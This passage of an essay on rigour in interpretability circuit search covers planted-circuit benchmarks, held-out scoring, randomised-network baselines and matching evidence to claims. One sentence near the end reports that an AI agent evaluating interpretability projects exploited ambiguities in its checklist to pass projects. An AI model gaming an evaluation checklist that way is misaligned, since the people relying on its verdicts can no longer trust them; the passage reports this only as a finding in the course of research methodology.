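A second method with a different bias is usually a better check than more runs of the first. After a greedy deletion search, a researcher could build a circuit by adding components, or learn a mask over all the connections at once. Li and Janson used learned masks to show that ACDC had kept about twice as many connections as necessary on one task. If the second method finds nothing better, the evidence is weaker, because both methods may have missed the same better circuit.

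Bounds can limit how far a search result could be from the best possible one, though so far only in very small networks. Hadad and colleagues found that searches with stronger guarantees took longer. Their fastest search returned the largest circuits, and the method that approaches the smallest possible circuit was the slowest.

A researcher can still search a smaller problem exactly, for example by testing every subset of the circuit that the approximate search returned. A circuit of 15 attention heads has 32,768 subsets, so testing each on 100 inputs takes about 3.3 million runs, which is manageable for a small model. In the exclusive-or network, this would reduce the five components to one. This method cannot find a smaller circuit that uses components outside the original circuit, so it supports only the claim that the circuit has no unnecessary components.

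Planted answers test the method rather than the particular result. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to contain known circuits. During training, they replaced a value in the known program and the matching value in the transformer, and rewarded the transformer for giving the same output as the program. They also replaced values in parts of the transformer outside the planted circuit, and penalised any change in the output. Without this penalty, those parts did some of the circuit's computation.

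Gupta and colleagues compared five search methods on 16 of these models. ACDC clearly did better than a method that learns a mask over components, although earlier tests on a few tasks had found little difference between the two. ACDC and EAP-IG did not differ significantly, but a test on 16 models does not prove that they are equally good. Plain attribution patching did badly. The researchers found that their training had left very small gradients, which may explain this, so attribution patching might do better on ordinary networks.

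The transformers each took about one to eight hours to train on one graphics card, and other researchers can download them. But they are very small, and each performs a single task. A method that fails on them is unlikely to be reliable on a large model, but success on them is much weaker evidence of how well a method will work on a large model.

### Testing the winner

Researchers should report the score that the search maximised separately from the result of the test of what they wanted to know. In a search for a circuit, the score might be a total of attribution scores, and the test might measure the circuit's faithfulness. In a search for an image that activates a neuron, the score might be the neuron's activation, and the test might measure how well people can use the image to predict the neuron's behaviour. If the score improves but the test result does not, the problem is probably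 the objective.

For circuits, Barez and colleagues suggest pairing the faithfulness test with its opposite, in which researchers disable the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour disappears. They recommend comparing both results with those for random sets of components the same size as the circuit.

Researchers should also score the winning candidate on inputs that no stage of the search used, especially after a long search. The best of ten equally good candidates scores about 1.5 standard errors too high on average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. According to *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013), the most common remedy is cross-validation, in which researchers choose the winner on one part of the data and score it on another. No method removes this bias in every case, and cross-validation can introduce other errors.

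A search may also be powerful enough to find something impressive in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same method on randomised versions of the network, for example with all the weights replaced by random ones. If the real network were no different from 99 such versions, it would have only a 1 in 100 chance of scoring higher than all of them.

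### Matching the evidence to the claim

Pandey points out that finding a circuit of a given size shows that this size is enough, but the claim that no smaller circuit exists needs a proof.

The same asymmetry suggests how much to report for different claims about neural networks. The table is an inference from this asymmetry and the cases in earlier sections, not a published standard.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
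|---|---|
| This circuit reproduces the behaviour | Faithfulness on held-out inputs, the patching method, and a comparison with random circuits of the same size |
| This is the smallest circuit we found | The evidence above, plus the search budget and the spread over restarts |
| No smaller circuit exists | A matching lower bound, or an exact search of a stated space |
| This component plays no part | Evidence that no equally good circuit contains it |
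| These two models work differently | Several runs on each model with the same settings and budget, and an exchange of parts between the circuits |
| No simple description fits this neuron | An exact search or a bound, and the full set of descriptions considered |

When researchers call a circuit minimal, they often mean only that it is the smallest they found. They can write "the smallest circuit we found" instead, which doesn't require a proof that no smaller circuit exists.

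A researcher who claims that a component is absent from a circuit can test this by repeating the search with the component forced in. If the search finds an equally good circuit, the claim is wrong. If it doesn't, the claim is only as reliable as the search, unless a bound covers every circuit that contains the component.

When researchers claim that two methods differ, the search budget matters as well as the spread between runs. Dodge and colleagues point out that if the method with the smaller budget wins, giving it more would not change the conclusion. If the method with the larger budget wins, the budget may be the reason.

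### Objections and replies

The most practical objection is the computing time required. ACDC took 8 minutes for one run on a coarse graph of GPT-2 Small, so running it on 100 resampled datasets would take more than 13 hours, and repeating its slower runs 100 times would take weeks. Barez and colleagues concede that their full set of tests may require too much computation for large studies.

Much of the scheme takes far less computation than this. The budget and the curve use information the researcher already has. For EAP-IG, a researcher can save each connection's score on each input, then average resampled sets of these scores without running the network again. Only testing the resulting circuits needs more runs. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest starting with new random draws, which take the least computation to vary and are often the most unstable factor. A researcher who doesn't have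 enough computing power to gather evidence for a strong claim can make a weaker one.

A second objection is that exact methods do not scale. Pandey discusses a much-studied cipher component whose smallest known circuit researchers have reduced from 108 gates to 88 over 25 years. The only lower bound available for it is 32, which comes from a simple count. For much smaller problems, Pandey certified all 121 claims of optimality, and checking a proof took about twice as long as finding it. Exact methods can therefore show how an approximate search behaves on small cases, but the gap may be different on large ones. For a large model, it is usually accurate to report that the optimality gap is unknown and to give the best result from each method, along with its budget.

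Fixed thresholds and checklists can also give a false sense of rigour. With a threshold of 0.8 overlap, two circuits of 1,000 connections can differ in about 110 connections each and still pass, while two circuits of seven connections fail if they differ in one each. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which used an AI agent to evaluate interpretability projects, found that the agent tended to use ambiguities in its checklist to pass projects. Even so, 80% of the projects failed on statistical significance, the most common problem. Publishing the numbers themselves lets readers apply a different standard.

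The hardest objection to answer is that a small optimality gap can make researchers trust a poor objective. When La Rosa and Gilpin's beam search missed the best formula for a neuron, it usually came close, but even the best formulas for those neurons matched poorly. Reporting only the gap would have made the formulas it found look nearly perfect. Reporting the score reveals this problem, but not an objective that gives high scores to wrong explanations. Detecting that requires a separate test of the explanation, and for many interpretability methods researchers do not yet agree on what that test should be.
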